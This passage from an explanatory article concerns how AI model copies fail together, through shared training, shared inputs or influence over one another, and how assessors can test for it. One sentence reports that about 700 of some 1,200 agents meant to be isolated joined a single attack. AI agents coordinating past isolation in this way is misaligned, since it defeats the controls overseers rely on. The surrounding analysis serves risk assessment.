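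Comparing these models' answers would therefore expose few of their shared mistakes. However, the measure does not show how often two models are wrong together, which is the quantity in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Random guessing is also a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two people who had studied from different books might choose the same one. Errors in the answer key could add to the agreement between accurate models, since both might give a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

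The same study simulated job applications to show the effect of correlation across many firms. Each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. With 20 firms and unrelated rankings, 0.75²⁰ of applicants, or 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some firms chose the same model by chance, which accounts for part of the difference. If all the firms used one model and the same job description, 75% would get none. Each firm rejects 75% of applicants in all three cases, so testing one firm's model alone could not distinguish between the cases.

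Correlations between forecasts are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no questions about events. The models' errors, measured as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods as possible causes, and notes that some models may have seen some answers in training.

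But errors defined this way are correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated, because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose half the questions resolve as yes, and two forecasters give random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.25, unrelated to each other or to the outcomes. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast a variance of 0.0625, so the two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.3125, or 0.8. The measured correlations are therefore weak evidence of a shared bias. They do imply that averaging the three forecasts would remove little of the error.

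Researchers have also revisited Knight and Leveson's question with AI models as the programmers. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) used 69 combinations of 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. As in 1986, groups of programs that vote were more reliable on average than single programs, but this improvement does not require independence. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) warns that programs can differ in text and meaning and still fail on the same inputs. Its test of independence covers twelve models and 224 problems.

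### When one copy's failure causes another's

In all these examples, copies fail together because they share something, such as weights, training data or a hard input. Someone who knew the shared cause could treat the copies as independent again. For example, once the company knows it has deployed the bad run, it can expect about 90 failures a day, give or take nine, provided the copies work on separate tasks.

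Copies that communicate can also influence each other. OpenAI had meant to isolate some 1,200 agents from one another, but in July 2026 about 700 of them joined a single attack, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

A simple model shows how influence changes the total. Suppose ten copies fail on their own, and each failure leads to r further failures on average, perhaps because a copy writes a mistake into a file that other copies read. The expected total is

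10 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 10/(1 − r),

as long as r is below 1 and most copies remain unaffected. The total is 20 if r is 0.5 and 100 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the failures can continue to spread until few susceptible copies are left. A test of isolated copies would find a failure rate of 1% in each case, because no copy in it can affect another.

Influence between copies also means that a failure rate measured in groups of ten may not apply to a deployment of 1,000, even if all the copies are identical. De Finetti's theorem treats ten cases as the start of a longer exchangeable sequence, so adding more cases must not change the probabilities for the first ten. But if the copies communicate, adding 990 others may change how the first ten behave.

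Influence can also lower the failure rate. A copy that reviews another's work may catch a mistake before it does harm. The reviewer will be least useful on inputs that are hard for both copies, and the same inputs are hard for two copies of one run.

A log of failures may not show whether copies influenced each other or responded to the same cause, since both produce clusters. An assessor can distinguish the two by randomly assigning some groups of copies to work in isolation and others to work with the connections they will have in deployment, and giving both the same mix of tasks. If the connected copies fail more often, the connections are responsible. Repeating this with groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 shows whether the failure rate rises with group size.

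Each connected group counts as one trial, however many copies it contains, because its members can affect each other. As with clean runs, bounding the share of groups with a spreading failure below 5% takes 59 groups without one. With 1,000 copies in each group, that is 59,000 copies, and the result covers only deployments with the same size and connections.
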